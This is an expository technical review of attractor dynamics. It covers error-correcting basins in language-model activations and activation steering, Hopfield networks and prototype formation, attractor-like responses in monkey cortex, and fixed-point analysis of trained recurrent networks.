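The differences between random pairs are the strictest control because the researchers built them the same way as the contrasts, but without a shared concept. The result for contrasts also held in five other models, at other layers and with other measures of the response. When the researchers gradually rotated the contrast directions towards random ones, p fell steadily from about 2.4 to 2.0.

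There is good evidence that models treat these directions differently, but the difference is small. The measured values may be too low because the contrasts only approximate whatever features the model uses. In a small artificial network with known features, p was 3 to 3.4 for the true directions and 2.3 to 2.6 for directions with a cosine similarity of about 0.8 to them. However, a high p doesn't guarantee that a direction is a feature. In preliminary searches for directions with the highest p, Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim found some that did not otherwise behave like features.

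They also discuss two other explanations for plateaus. Training may make a model robust to small changes in general, without a specific mechanism for correcting features. Alternatively, real activations may lie on a curved surface within activation space, and the layers may move nearby points back towards it. Neither explanation requires each concept to have one fixed direction.

The plateaus in Gemma-2-9B seem to conflict with the exception that Janiak and colleagues reported for Gemma. The exception may depend on the version of the model or on how the activations were perturbed, since one group rotated them at constant length and the other moved them along straight lines.

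### The circular probe

A single push shows only the edge of a plateau. Finlayson, Pernice and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Activations Inhabit Privileged Error-Correcting Basins*, follow a full circle through the space instead. For an activation x, the circle is

γ(θ) = ‖x‖ (u sin θ + x̂ cos θ)

where x̂ is x scaled to length 1, and u is a direction of length 1 perpendicular to x. At θ = 0 the circle passes through x, at 90° it points along u, and at 180° it reaches -x. Every point on it has the same length as x. The researchers run the whole circle through one or more layers f, which gives a closed curve η(θ) = f(γ(θ)), and then measure two things:

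- Norm growth, ‖η(θ)‖/‖γ(θ)‖, is the factor by which the layers lengthen the activation.
- Speed, ‖dη/dθ‖, is how fast the output moves as θ changes. Low speed means that the layers bring nearby points closer together, relative to other parts of the circle.

The researchers tested Llama, OLMo and Qwen models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, and compared real activations with three artificial kinds. The first kind had random directions and realistic lengths. The second was made by shuffling each unit's values among real activations, which preserves each unit's mean and variance. The third was sampled from a Gaussian distribution with the mean and covariance of real activations.

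Real activations typically grew slightly in length and lay in a zone of modest growth, with faster growth around it. Shuffled and Gaussian activations lay in a similar zone, but at many layers they shrank. A threshold on growth in length could therefore often separate real activations from artificial ones. AUROC measures this separation as the probability that a random example of one kind ranks above a random example of the other, where 0.5 is chance. Against Gaussian activations, the best layer reached an AUROC of 0.983 in Llama, 0.997 in OLMo and 0.965 in Qwen, but some late layers were close to chance.

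When artificial activations passed through further layers, their growth approached that of real activations. Finlayson and colleagues take this as evidence that the layers correct the artificial activations. The result is consistent with correction, but two activations can grow at the same rate and still be far apart.

Speed gives a more direct picture of separate regions. The researchers drew circles through pairs of real activations and ran them through several layers. The speed was low around each activation and high between them, so the layers were pushing the two apart. Pairs of artificial activations usually shared one low-speed zone with no such barrier. The height of the barrier separated 128 real pairs from artificial ones with these AUROC values:

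| Model | Against shuffled activations | Against Gaussian activations |
|---|---|---|
| OLMo 3 7B | 0.996 | 0.984 |
| Qwen 3 8B | 0.986 | 0.938 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.980 | 0.963 |

The speed profiles of real and artificial activations did not differ significantly over a single layer. This fits the finding that plateaus in GPT-2 Large build up over many layers.

In some experiments, Finlayson and colleagues removed the context, leaving only the current token and a beginning-of-text marker. This isolates the MLPs, because attention has almost no other tokens to draw on. They kept the marker because some models, particularly Llama, behave strangely without it. Norm growth profiles looked similar with the full context, so removing it does not explain them. The researchers call the low-speed zones attracting basins, though they may not be basins in the strict sense.

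### Steering from English to Chinese

Steering means adding a vector to a model's activations to change its behaviour. The vector often has to be surprisingly large, and work on error correction suggests two possible reasons. Patrawala and colleagues propose that the vector has to exceed what the next layer can cancel. They found that the next layer's ability to cancel begins to weaken once a layer's contribution is more than doubled. Finlayson and colleagues propose that the vector has to move the activation across a boundary into another region, in which case a vector that is too large can overshoot that region.

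They tested this idea by steering Llama 3.1 8B from English to Chinese. The steering vector was the difference between the mean layer-16 activations for Chinese and English Wikipedia text. Along this direction, they found two low-speed zones, one where activations led to English tokens and one where they led to Chinese tokens. They also found two zones along a direction associated with refusing requests, and moving one token's activation between them could make a model refuse a harmless request.

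If the zones matter, the best push should end at the point of lowest speed in the neighbouring zone, and its strength should differ from token to token. The researchers compared four ways of choosing the strength:

- Untuned: the full difference between the two means.
- Tuned: the single strength that worked best on 1,000 other activations from English Wikipedia.
- Adaptive: for each token, the strength that reaches the lowest-speed point of the neighbouring zone. If the only other zone lay in the opposite direction, they did not steer. If there was no other zone, which happened for fewer than 0.5% of tokens, they used the tuned strength.
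- Oracle: for each token, the strength that worked best when they tried many and looked at the outputs.

They tested each method on 10,000 tokens from English Wikipedia and 10,000 from other web text. The table shows how often the model's most probable next token was Chinese. The other outputs were either in another script or neutral, such as punctuation.

| Strength | Chinese, Wikipedia | Chinese, other web text | Non-Chinese, other web text |
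|---|---|---|---|
| Untuned | 59.2% | 58.6% | 18.7% |
| Tuned | 68.1% | 74.8% | 8.2% |
| Adaptive | 69.1% | 77.9% | 6.6% |
| Oracle | 79.1% | 82.4% | 3.9% |

Most of the improvement over the untuned vector came from tuning a single strength. The adaptive method added 3.1 percentage points on other web text, about two fifths of the remaining gap to the oracle, but only 1 point on Wikipedia. These gains are modest but statistically significant, and the method set nearly all its strengths without using the tokens the model produced. The positions of the low-speed zones therefore carry some information about how far to push. Only the oracle also varied the strength from token to token, so the test can't show how much of the gain a simpler rule for adjusting it would have achieved.

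## The attractor model of recognition

In the attractor model of recognition, an input sets the starting state of a recurrent network, which updates its state repeatedly until the state stops changing. The attractor it reaches is the answer. A category is a basin of attraction, so two inputs belong to the same category if they lead to the same attractor. Plateaus in a language model resemble these basins, but activations pass through each of the model's layers only once.

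### Hopfield's network

Hopfield (1982), in *Neural networks and physical systems with emergent collective computational abilities*, gave the model its standard form. Each of N units has a connection to every other unit and takes one of two values. Hopfield used 1 and 0, but most later work uses 1 and -1, which simplifies the formulas. Units update one at a time in random order. Unit i adds up its weighted inputs,

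h_i = Σ_j W_ij x_j

and becomes 1 if h_i is positive and -1 if it is negative. If h_i is zero, the unit keeps its value.

To store the patterns ξ¹, …, ξⁿ, one sets the weights directly, without gradient descent:

W_ij = Σ_s ξ_i^s ξ_j^s, with W_ii = 0

For each pattern, the Hebbian rule raises the weight between units that have the same value and lowers the weight between units with different values.

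Suppose we store only (1, 1, -1, -1). The weight is 1 between units 1 and 2 and between units 3 and 4, and -1 between all other pairs. If we start from (-1, 1, -1, -1), with the first unit flipped, its input is

h_1 = (1)(1) + (-1)(-1) + (-1)(-1) = 3

so the unit switches to 1, which restores the pattern. The inputs to the other three units are 1, -1 and -1, which match their current values, so they don't change even if they update first.

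### Why the state settles

Hopfield assigned each state an energy:

E = −½ Σ_i Σ_j W_ij x_i x_j

When one unit changes by Δx_i and the others stay fixed, the energy changes by ΔE = −Δx_i h_i. A unit only moves in the direction of its input, so Δx_i and h_i have the same sign and the energy falls. In the example, Δx_1 = 2 and h_1 = 3, and the energy falls from 0 to −6. The network has finitely many states and can't return to one with higher energy, so it must stop at a state that no single update changes.

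The proof requires units to update one at a time. For example, suppose two units have a weight of 1 between them and start in the state (1, -1). If both update at once, each takes the other's value, and the state alternates between (-1, 1) and (1, -1) forever. If one updates first, both then have the same value and the state stops changing.

The weights must also be symmetric (W_ij = W_ji). Hopfield tried random asymmetric weights in networks of 30 units. Most runs still reached a stable state, but some ended in a short cycle or wandered within a small region.

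Storing a pattern also stores its mirror image, because reversing every sign leaves the weights unchanged. The state (-1, -1, -1, -1) is equally far from the stored pattern (1, 1, -1, -1) and its mirror image (-1, -1, 1, 1), and whichever unit updates first will flip. If that is unit 1 or 2, the network settles at the stored pattern, and if it is unit 3 or 4, the network settles at the mirror image. When units update in random order, an ambiguous input therefore reaches each attractor with some probability, so its category isn't fixed.

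### Crosstalk and capacity

Storing more patterns makes them interfere with each other. When the state is pattern 1, the input to unit i is (N − 1)ξ_i¹ plus crosstalk from the other patterns. For n random patterns stored in N units, the crosstalk averages zero and has a typical size of √((n − 1)(N − 1)). With 100 units, the pattern's own contribution has size 99, while the crosstalk is typically about 20 for 5 patterns and 37 for 15. A unit flips to the wrong value when the crosstalk has the opposite sign to the pattern's own contribution and is larger.

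Hopfield's simulations used units with values of 0 and 1, which makes the crosstalk relatively larger. With 100 units, 5 stored patterns were almost always stable. With 15, about half settled into stable states with fewer than five errors, and the rest ended far from where they started. He put the practical limit at about 0.15N patterns for a network of N units.

*Prototype Analysis in Hopfield Networks with Hebbian Learning* (McAlister, Robins and Szymanski, 2024) reviews later calculations of how many random patterns a very large network of N units can store. Above about 0.138N patterns, none remains stable. Recall without any errors is possible only up to N/(4 ln N) patterns. For 1,000 units, these limits are about 138 and 36 patterns.

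Spurious attractors, stable states that nobody stored, can appear well below capacity. One example is a mixture of three random patterns, in which each unit takes the value it has in at least two of them. The mixture agrees with each pattern in about three quarters of the units, so each pattern s contributes (N/2)ξ_i^s to the input of unit i. The sum of these contributions has the same sign as the majority value, so the mixture is stable even though the three patterns are unrelated.

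Hopfield stored 5 patterns in 30 units and started the network from random states. About 85% of runs ended at one of the 5 patterns or their mirror images, 5% ended very near one, and 10% ended in stable states "of no obvious meaning". Some of these ten attractors were 20 times more likely to be reached than others, so basins can differ greatly in size. When the starting state differed from the nearest stored pattern in at most 5 units, the network reached that pattern more than 90% of the time. When it differed in 12 units, this fell to 20%.

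### How examples merge into a prototype

Similar patterns interfere with each other more than random ones do, and this interference turns a memory model into a model of categories. Hopfield stored eight patterns in a network of 100 units and made two of them similar. When the two differed in 30 units, both were usually stable. With a difference of 20 units, they usually kept separate attractors, but in shifted positions. With a difference of 10, they often merged into a single attractor.

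McAlister and colleagues analyse this merging for many examples of one category. Each example is a copy of a prototype ψ in which each unit is flipped with probability p. For any two units i and j, the product of the example's values is ψ_iψ_j if both or neither flipped, and −ψ_iψ_j if only one did. The average product is (1 − 2p)²ψ_iψ_j, so storing n examples has roughly the same effect on the weights as storing the prototype itself n(1 − 2p)² times.

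With 100 examples and p = 0.2, this factor is 36. If the network starts at one of the examples, some of its units differ from the prototype. The example's own trace in the weights pushes each of these units to keep its current value with a strength of about N, but the other 99 examples push it towards the prototype's value with a strength of about 99 × 0.6³ × N ≈ 21N. The unit therefore flips, and the state moves towards the prototype, which was not among the training examples.

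A network can hold up to about 0.138N prototypes, the same limit as for individual patterns, but each prototype can stand for any number of examples. In *Classifying States of the Hopfield Network with Improved Accuracy, Generalization, and Interpretability*, McAlister, Robins and Szymanski (2025) stored 100 examples of each of 20 prototypes in networks of 256 units, which can hold only about 35 patterns. None of the 2,000 examples was stable, but prototypes were. If there are too many examples to store individually but too few, or too varied, to support a prototype, the network may have only spurious attractors.

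The Hebbian rule merges patterns by similarity alone. It can therefore merge two similar classes even when the difference between them matters, and it can split one class into several prototypes.

### Telling prototypes from spurious attractors

A prototype and a meaningless mixture are both stable states that the network was not trained to store. Gorman, Robins and Knott (2017), in *Hopfield networks as a model of prototype-based category learning*, showed how to distinguish trained, spurious and prototype attractors. Their method extends earlier work by Robins and McCallum, who compared how stable the values of different units are.

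The energy of unit i is −½x_ih_i, which is negative if the unit would keep its value and positive if it would flip. In the four-unit example, every unit has energy −1.5 at the stored pattern. If the first unit is flipped, its energy becomes +1.5 and the energy of each other unit becomes −0.5. The stability ratio compares the total energy of the least stable tenth of the units with that of the most stable tenth. The ratio differs between kinds of attractor, but Robins and McCallum found that the best cutoff for separating trained from spurious states varied from network to network.

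McAlister and colleagues instead sorted the energies of all 256 units and gave the full list to a classifier. They trained it on states from 10 networks and tested it on 100 others. Simple classifiers, including linear ones, often did better than the stability ratio. The trained examples in these networks were unstable, so a single unit with positive energy would identify them. The harder and more useful task is separating prototypes from spurious attractors, which were about as numerous as the 2,000 examples. All the data was artificial, so the results don't show how well the method would work on natural categories.

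### Dense associative memories

In 2016 Krotov and Hopfield introduced dense associative memories, which reduce crosstalk by changing the energy function to

E = −Σ_s F(Σ_i ξ_i^s x_i)

where F(z) is z^k for positive z and 0 otherwise. The inner sum measures how well the state matches pattern s. With k = 2, the network behaves much like Hopfield's original. Suppose the state matches one pattern with a sum of 60 and another with a sum of 40. With k = 2, the better match contributes 2.25 times as much to the energy, but with k = 10 it contributes about 58 times as much. Patterns that match only partly then have little influence, so the network can store more of them. McAlister and colleagues also describe a proof by Demircigil and others that replacing the power with an exponential lets the number of patterns grow exponentially with N, while the basins remain almost as large as in the original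 network.

The power also affects how the network represents categories. Krotov and Hopfield trained the stored vectors on handwritten digits by gradient descent instead of copying examples into them. With small powers, the trained vectors represented features shared by many digits, and many vectors together determined each answer. With large powers, they represented whole prototypical digits, and a single vector could determine the answer. In a later experiment, they started with an image of random noise and adjusted it until the network classified it with high confidence. Small powers produced speckled noise, while a power of about 30 produced recognizable digits.

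These prototypes arise differently from those in McAlister's analysis, where Hebbian weights produce prototypes at k = 2 because many similar examples add up. A network can classify by prototypes or by features, and we can't necessarily tell which from its accuracy, because changing from one to the other had little effect on the error rate for digits.

### How attractors appear and vanish during learning

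The Hebbian formula gives the final weights but not the order in which attractors form. Essex, Janson and colleagues (2025) tracked this order in *Memorisation and forgetting in a learning Hopfield neural network*, using a continuous-valued Hopfield network with 81 units. They presented six random patterns in a repeating cycle while the weights changed gradually. At many points during learning, they froze the weights, removed the input and looked for fixed points.

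At first the only attractor was the origin. The origin then became unstable, and two new attractors appeared beside it. The same happens in the map x → tanh(ax) when a rises past 1. Such a sudden change in the number or stability of fixed points is called a bifurcation.

Later attractors appeared together with a saddle, a fixed point that attracts along some directions and repels along others. Saddles that repel along only one direction can form the borders between basins. The reverse event destroys a memory when an attractor and a saddle move towards each other, meet and vanish. We can see this in one dimension by adding a constant b to the earlier example, which gives x → tanh(2x + b). As b rises from 0, the repeller at 0 and the attractor at about -0.957 move towards each other, and at b ≈ 0.53 they meet near -0.71. For larger b, every starting point leads to the positive attractor. So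 a small, smooth change in the weights can suddenly wipe out a category.

In one set of six patterns, five shared a single attractor early on. Some patterns later gained their own attractors, but one of these patterns then lost its attractor. At the end, two patterns still shared an attractor, and there were three spurious attractors. With another random set, each of the six patterns had its own attractor. Both sets were well below the capacity limit, so the number of patterns alone doesn't predict whether each will form a separate category.

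### Morphed images in monkey cortex

If the brain recognizes objects by settling, its responses to similar images should start out different and become alike. In *Converging Neuronal Activity in Inferior Temporal Cortex*, Akrami, Liu and colleagues (2009) tested this prediction in a region of the monkey brain that responds to complex objects. They trained two monkeys on 12 pairs of photographs and made nine intermediate images for each pair. A monkey saw one image for 320 milliseconds, waited 700 to 1,100 milliseconds, and then chose which of the two originals the image resembled more.

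The researchers recorded from 154 neurons and analysed the 128 that responded at least 10% more strongly to one of the two originals, which they called the effective image. Responses peaked about 120 milliseconds after the image appeared, when they varied almost linearly with the mixture. By 400 to 500 milliseconds, responses to mixtures on the effective side no longer depended on the exact mixture. Responses to mixtures closer to the effective image converged sooner. Responses to mixtures on the other side remained graded.

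To explain this, they simulated a recurrent network of 2,500 units with Hebbian weights. The network could store about 250 patterns and included adaptation, the tendency of neurons to respond less after recent activity.

| Patterns stored in the simulation | Mixtures that converged |
|---|---|
| None, with adaptation | None |
| 160, including both originals | Those near either original |
| 20, including one of the originals | All, to the stored original |
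| 160, including one of the originals | Those closer to the stored original |

The last version fits the recordings best. It also shows how storing more patterns can shrink a basin. Akrami and colleagues justify storing only one original by how they chose neurons. A neuron that responds strongly to the effective image probably belongs to a local network that stores that image, while the other image may be stored elsewhere. This is plausible, but they did not test it independently.

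The model also fits the recordings only partly. The neurons' responses converged gradually, starting while the image was still visible, but the simulated responses converged abruptly after most of the input had faded. The simulated basins were too wide. More complex forms of adaptation could produce the same pattern without attractors, and the convergence could come from another brain area. The neurons' late responses were flat across the whole effective side, while the monkeys' choices changed almost linearly across the middle of the range, so the flat responses do not correspond directly to behaviour.

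### Other recordings

An average over many trials can hide settling. If an ambiguous image leads to one attractor on half the trials and to another on the rest, the average response lies between the two. It therefore helps to compare responses to the same image when the subject interprets it differently. Liu and Jagadeesh (2008), in *Modulation of neural responses in inferotemporal cortex*, found that neurons' responses to an ambiguous mixture followed how the monkey classified it in that session. *Single-Cell Responses to Face Adaptation in the Human Medial Temporal Lobe* similarly reports that when a person recognized a morphed face as the one a neuron responded to, the neuron fired about as much as it did for the original picture. Both results fit the attractor model, but the neurons could also be reflecting a decision made elsewhere in the brain.

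Other responses look gradual. Emadi and Esteky (2013) found in *Neural Representation of Ambiguous Visual Objects in the Inferior Temporal Cortex* that as they made images more ambiguous, responses started later, ended earlier and gradually weakened. Results from the hippocampus, a region involved in memory and navigation, are also divided. Fakhoury and colleagues describe an experiment in which rats learned a square and a circular enclosure and then explored intermediate shapes. The rats' neurons switched abruptly from the square pattern to the circular one. Another group found more gradual changes in a similar experiment.

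### Recognition before convergence

The timing of the responses in Akrami's recordings weakens the claim that recognition always requires settling. Between 100 and 200 milliseconds, 124 of the 128 neurons already responded more strongly to the effective original than to the other one. This is partly a result of how the researchers chose the effective original, which they based on responses from 75 to 375 milliseconds, a window which includes this period. But the early responses also varied systematically across the mixtures, so another brain area could have used them to distinguish the originals well before the responses converged.

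The monkeys also had ample time because they had to wait before choosing, so the task cannot show whether fast recognition depends on convergence. Convergence could still help with difficult images. *Neural signature of the perceptual decision in the neural population responses* (2022) compared monkeys categorizing images with monkeys only viewing them. When the monkeys categorized correctly, the neurons carried more information about the category, and the gain was larger for more ambiguous images. Recurrent processing could explain this gain, but so could attention or signals sent back by other areas.

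### An attractor network on top of feedforward features

A feedforward network could do the initial separation quickly, and a recurrent network could then clean up the result. *Brain-like combination of feedforward and recurrent network components achieves prototype extraction* (2022) tests this arrangement on handwritten digits. A feedforward stage turns each image into the activity of 100 groups of 100 units. The units in each group compete, so that few are active. Recurrent connections among the groups then update this activity for 20 steps. Both stages learn without labels, using a Hebbian rule.

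The recurrent network failed when it was trained directly on the raw images. Different digits share many pixels, so the cosine similarity between most pairs of images was around 0.5. Crosstalk from different patterns tends to cancel out when the patterns are random, but it adds up when they overlap. When given an image of a 5, the network settled into a spurious pattern.

To measure the effect of each stage, the researchers divided the average similarity within a digit class by the average similarity across all images. A higher ratio means more distinct classes.

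| Representation | Ratio |
|---|---|
| Raw images | 1.37 |
| Raw images after settling | 1.47 |
| Feedforward features | 3.79 |
| Feedforward features after settling | 7.54 |

Settling barely improved the ratio for the raw images but doubled it for the features. In this model, the recurrent stage sharpens categories that the feedforward stage has already begun to separate.

Some digits had more than one attractor, with separate prototypes for upright and slanted 1s and for 7s with and without a bar. A 9 with an open loop settled at a prototype for 4. The 1,000 test images led to 46 distinct end states when states with a cosine similarity above 0.5 counted as the same, and 248 when the threshold was 0.9. The number of categories in such a network therefore depends partly on how similar two end states must be to count as the same.

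Settling also made the representations more resistant to damage. The researchers trained a linear classifier on the feedforward features of undistorted digits, then tested it on images distorted in nine ways. At every distortion level above the mildest, the classifier was more accurate on the settled states, which it had never been trained on, than on the features. For three of the nine distortions, however, it was more accurate on the unsettled features. Although settling can remove noise, it can also pull a damaged digit to the wrong prototype.

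## Finding attractors in a trained recurrent network

Hopfield set the weights of his network with a formula, so he knew in advance which patterns should be attractors. Researchers who train a recurrent network by gradient descent don't know this in advance, so they have to search for the attractors. The network may have an attractor for each category, attractors unrelated to its task, or none that its states ever reach.

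One way to find attractors is to run the network with a constant input until its state stops changing, but this misses the saddles that can separate the attractors' basins. *Opening the Black Box* (Sussillo and Barak, 2012) introduced a search that finds both.

### The search procedure

The search minimizes a measure of how fast the state is moving. For a network that updates in steps, *The Forward-Backward Disconnect* (2026), a survey, gives it as

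q(h) = ½ ‖F(h, x) − h‖²

where h is the state, x is the input and F is the update rule. The vector F(h, x) − h is the step that the network would take from h, so q is zero only at a fixed point. The procedure is as follows:

1. Freeze the weights and hold the input constant. Many studies set the input to zero.
2. Run the network on its task, record the states it passes through, and pick several hundred of them as starting points.
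3. From each starting point, adjust h to lower q, using gradient descent or a similar method. This moves h through the state space without running the network.
4. Sort the end points by q. If q is zero to within numerical error, the point is a fixed point. If q is small but clearly above zero, it is a slow point. Merge duplicates.
5. Compute the Jacobian of F with respect to h at each point.
6. Read its eigenvalues to tell whether a fixed point is an attractor, a repeller or a saddle, which has absolute values both above and below 1.
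7. Start the network just to either side of each saddle and see which attractors it reaches.

The third step finds points that running the network would miss. For example, if we start at 0.1 with the map x → tanh(2x), running the map leads to the attractor at 0.957, but lowering q leads to the repeller at 0. Lowering q leads to 0 from any start between about -0.44 and 0.44, and to one of the two attractors from starts further out.

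The map x → tanh(2x + b) has a slow point when b = 0.55, just past the value at which the negative attractor vanishes. No fixed point remains near -0.71, but the map moves a state there by only about 0.009 per step. A state that starts at -1 needs 26 steps to get past 0, then only three more to reach 0.98. Sussillo and Barak call such a point the ghost of a fixed point. *A ghost mechanism* (2025) shows that in a network with many units, if all directions but one are stable at a slow point, nearby states quickly collapse onto a single path and then move slowly along it.

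Linearizing at a slow point makes sense only for displacements large enough that their effect outweighs the leftover drift, but small enough that the curvature of F does not matter.

### From eigenvalues to memory

An eigenvalue also shows how long a disturbance to the network lasts. Each step multiplies a disturbance along a direction with eigenvalue λ by λ, so after n steps it has changed by a factor of λⁿ, and its size halves after ln 0.5 / ln|λ| steps. Many studies report the time constant 1/|ln|λ||, the number of steps after which about 37% of the disturbance remains.

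| Absolute value of λ | Steps until half remains | Time constant |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 | 1.4 |
| 0.9 | 7 | 9.5 |
| 0.99 | 69 | 99.5 |
| 0.999 | 693 | 999.5 |

Small differences near 1 therefore matter a great deal, but the difference between 0.1 and 0.5 hardly matters for tasks longer than a few steps.

### Categories held over a delay

Sussillo and Barak trained a network of 1,000 units to remember three bits. Each of three inputs occasionally sent a pulse of 1 or -1, and the matching output had to hold the sign of the last pulse. A search from 600 starting points found 26 distinct fixed points. Eight were attractors, one for each combination of bits. Sixteen were saddles with a single unstable direction. The other two had four unstable directions and served no obvious purpose.

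To test whether the network used the saddles, the researchers varied the strength of a pulse that flips one bit. As they raised it from zero, the state came closer to a saddle and then crossed to the other attractor. Each of the eight memories has its own basin, much as in a Hopfield network, although nobody designed these basins.

In *Computing by Robust Transience*, Chaisangmongkon, Swaminathan and colleagues (2017) trained ten networks on a task that monkeys also perform. The network receives a direction of motion from one of two arbitrary categories. After a delay of about one second, it receives another direction and has to report whether the two belong to the same category. Training stopped when the networks matched the monkeys' accuracy of 89%.

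Before the first stimulus, the network's state rests at an attractor. While the stimulus is on, the network has a different set of attractors, one for each direction, and those of the same category are close together. The state moves towards them, but the stimulus ends and these attractors disappear before the state reaches them. During the delay, the state follows one of two narrowing paths, one for each category. Chaisangmongkon and colleagues call these paths tunnels, because nearby states flow towards the middle of the path. When the second stimulus arrives, the two paths split into four, one for each combination of categories, and these lead to two attractors that stand for "match" and "non-match".

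The answer is therefore an attractor, but the memory of the category doesn't have to be. The state slows down near the end of each tunnel, close to a fixed point that was stable in some networks and a saddle in others, even though all were trained the same way. All the networks did the task at the usual delay, but when the delay was much longer, some kept the category and others settled into the resting state or a random answer. Stable points for the categories were more likely to form when the delay varied between 0.8 and 2 seconds during training. The networks' activity resembled recordings from the monkeys' brains in many respects, but we can't tell from the recordings which of the two kinds of memory the monkeys use.

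*Understanding and Controlling Memory in Recurrent Neural Networks* (2019) measured this difference in networks that had to remember the class of an image. The search found one slow point for each class, and the output layer assigned each point to the right class. The slower the point, the better the network remembered that class over delays longer than those in training. The speed of a point can therefore be more useful for predicting memory than whether the point is an attractor.

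### Text classifiers that add up evidence

A network that reads a review word by word keeps receiving new evidence. If it settled into a "positive" basin after the first kind word, later criticism would have to push it out again. In *Reverse engineering recurrent networks for sentiment classification reveals line attractor dynamics*, Maheswaranathan, Williams and colleagues (2019) studied how trained networks avoid this. They trained four types of recurrent network on three collections of reviews to tell positive reviews from negative ones, then searched for fixed points with the input set to zero.

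For each type, about 500 near-fixed points were found, lying along a curve instead of in two clusters. Words such as "amazing" pushed the state towards one end and words such as "horrible" towards the other, while neutral words barely moved it. The output depends on how far along the curve the state is. A mildly positive review can therefore leave the state just past the middle, where it stays. If there were two basins, the state would continue to the positive end. The two categories are directions of movement along the same curve, with no barrier between them.

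The eigenvalues fit this account. In an LSTM (a common recurrent network whose gates control what it keeps) trained on Yelp reviews, the slowest direction ran along the curve and had a time constant of about 1,000 words, while the next two had time constants of about 100 words. The average review has about 175 words, so by the end of it the slowest direction retains about 84% of what the first word contributed, and the next two retain about 17%.

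This mechanism amounts to counting positive and negative words. A model that ignores word order did nearly as well, scoring 93.4% on the Yelp reviews compared with 95.1% for the LSTM. The LSTM's extra accuracy probably comes from something the line does not capture, such as the effect of "not" in "not bad".

The linear approximation's error was only about 10% after one step, but errors built up over a review, and a version of the LSTM that used only the linear approximations classified much worse. One of the networks, a plain recurrent network trained on Yelp reviews, also had an unstable oscillation.

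In *The geometry of integration in text classification RNNs* (2020), Aitken, Ramasesh and colleagues extended the analysis to more than two classes. With three classes of news article, the near-fixed points filled a triangle, and with four they filled a tetrahedron. In general, N classes gave an (N − 1)-dimensional simplex.

Suppose each word is evidence for one of three classes and adds that class's vector to the state. If the three vectors sum to zero, a text with 5, 3 and 2 words for the three classes produces the same state as one with 15, 13 and 12. Only the differences between the counts affect the state, and with N classes there are N − 1 independent differences. When Aitken and colleagues trained networks on an artificial language of this kind with up to ten classes, N − 1 dimensions accounted for more than 95% of the variance of the states.

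The corners of this simplex are arranged like the class means in neural collapse. In neural collapse the representations gather at the corners, but here the states also fill the space between them. Output weights can therefore form a simplex even when the classes haven't shrunk to points.

Other kinds of label produced attractors with other shapes. Star ratings produced a plane, with one direction for how positive a review was and another for how strongly it was worded. Two emotion labels that could apply independently produced a square, because the network had to track a total for each label. A strong penalty on large weights could reduce the attractor's number of dimensions.

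*Interpretation of the Intent Detection Problem as Dynamics in a Low-dimensional Space* (2024) found saddles as well as stable points in networks trained to sort text requests into seven intents. The labels "saddle" and "stable" can make slow points look more different than they are. An eigenvalue of 0.999 counts as stable and one of 1.001 as unstable, but over a 20-word sentence they shrink or grow a disturbance by only about 2%.

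### Why a perfect line is fragile

A line on which every point is fixed is called a continuous attractor, and almost any change to the weights destroys it. Ságodi, Martín-Sánchez and colleagues (2024), in *Back to the Continuous Attractor*, illustrate this with two units that inhibit each other:

dx₁/dt = −x₁ + max(0, 1 − w x₂)

dx₂/dt = −x₂ + max(0, 1 − w x₁)

These equations give a rate of change in continuous time, so a disturbance dies out if its eigenvalue is negative and persists if the eigenvalue is 0. When w = 1, every point on the segment from (1, 0) to (0, 1) is a fixed point. The eigenvalue is 0 along the segment and -2 across it.

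If we lower w to 0.99, only one fixed point remains, an attractor near the middle. If we raise it to 1.01, the middle becomes a saddle and the two ends become attractors. So if each end stood for a category, a 1% change in the weights would determine whether the network had one basin or two.

Over short times, however, the three versions behave almost identically. The eigenvalue along the segment is now -0.01 or 0.01, so a state takes about 69 time units to halve or double its distance from the middle. A state pushed off the segment halves its distance from it in about 0.35 time units.

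Ságodi and colleagues use a theorem by Fenichel to show that this holds generally. If the continuous attractor is bounded and attracts nearby states at a rate clearly above zero, a small enough change to the dynamics leaves a slow, attracting surface of the same shape close to the original. They also bound the loss of memory by showing that, averaged over all starting positions on the surface, a state drifts in time t by at most t times the highest speed on the surface.

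They then trained recurrent networks of several types to remember an angle. The trained networks contained a slow ring, most often with alternating attractors and saddles. The number of attractors varied widely between networks, but this made little difference over the 256 steps used in training. In the long run, networks with fewer attractors had larger errors, because every remembered angle drifts to a nearby attractor. With eight evenly spaced attractors and saddles halfway between them, the average error would be about 11°. With four, it would be about 22°.

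*Divisive Normalization Shapes Low-Rank Slow Manifolds for Continuous Working Memory* (2026) reports that the highest speed on such a surface was between 0.0001 and 0.001 in a network trained to remember a target's position. At 0.001, the bound allows an average drift of 0.1 over 100 time units.

This is a good reply to the claim that continuous attractors are too fragile to matter, but it does not show that every memory network must be close to one. Ságodi and colleagues added noise to the states during training, which favours attracting surfaces, and they analysed only networks that did the task well. Their results also qualify a claim in *The Forward-Backward Disconnect* that networks trained on the same task converge to dynamically equivalent solutions. The solutions often seem equivalent over the length of the task, but they can differ in the number of attractors and in the stability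 of a given point.

### Borders and moving fixed points

Two recent methods directly locate the border between basins, which eigenvalues can't show. *Detecting Invariant Manifolds in ReLU-Based RNNs* (2025) starts at a saddle and traces backwards to find the set of states that flow into it. In a network trained to choose between two options, this set separated the basins of two attractors. *Finding separatrices of dynamical flows with Deep Koopman Eigenfunctions* (2025) trains a second network to compute a function of the state that is zero exactly on the border. One can then follow the function's gradient to the border, or use it to design an efficient push that changes the decision.

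A fixed point can also move while the network is running. *Riding the Fixed-Point Curve* (2026) analyses the Continuous Thought Machine, an image classifier that updates its state over a series of ticks. The information that feeds into the update changes at every tick, so each tick applies a different map. The researchers therefore froze that information at each tick and searched for the fixed point of the resulting map. Every fixed point they found was attracting, and the largest eigenvalue had a median absolute value of 0.15. The state nearly reached each fixed point, but by then the fixed point had moved, so the state followed it one tick behind.

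Untrained copies of the network also had attracting fixed points, with a median of 0.05. Finding such points in this design is therefore not evidence that the network has learned categories or anything else.

### Checking a claimed attractor

A search can return fixed points that the network never comes near. One can check for this by measuring the distance from each point to the nearest state recorded during the task. *Implementing Inductive bias for different navigation tasks through diverse RNN attractors* (2020) reports that an agent's position could at first be decoded from the relaxed states of a navigation network, but accuracy began to fall after about 25 steps of relaxation, as the states moved on to fixed points that were irrelevant to the task.

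A distant fixed point can still matter. Sussillo and Barak trained a network to produce sine waves of 51 frequencies and found a fixed point in the middle of each oscillation. The network's state stayed far from these points, but the eigenvalues of the linear approximation around each one accurately predicted the oscillation's frequency. We can judge whether a distant point matters by testing whether its linear approximation predicts the network's behavior.

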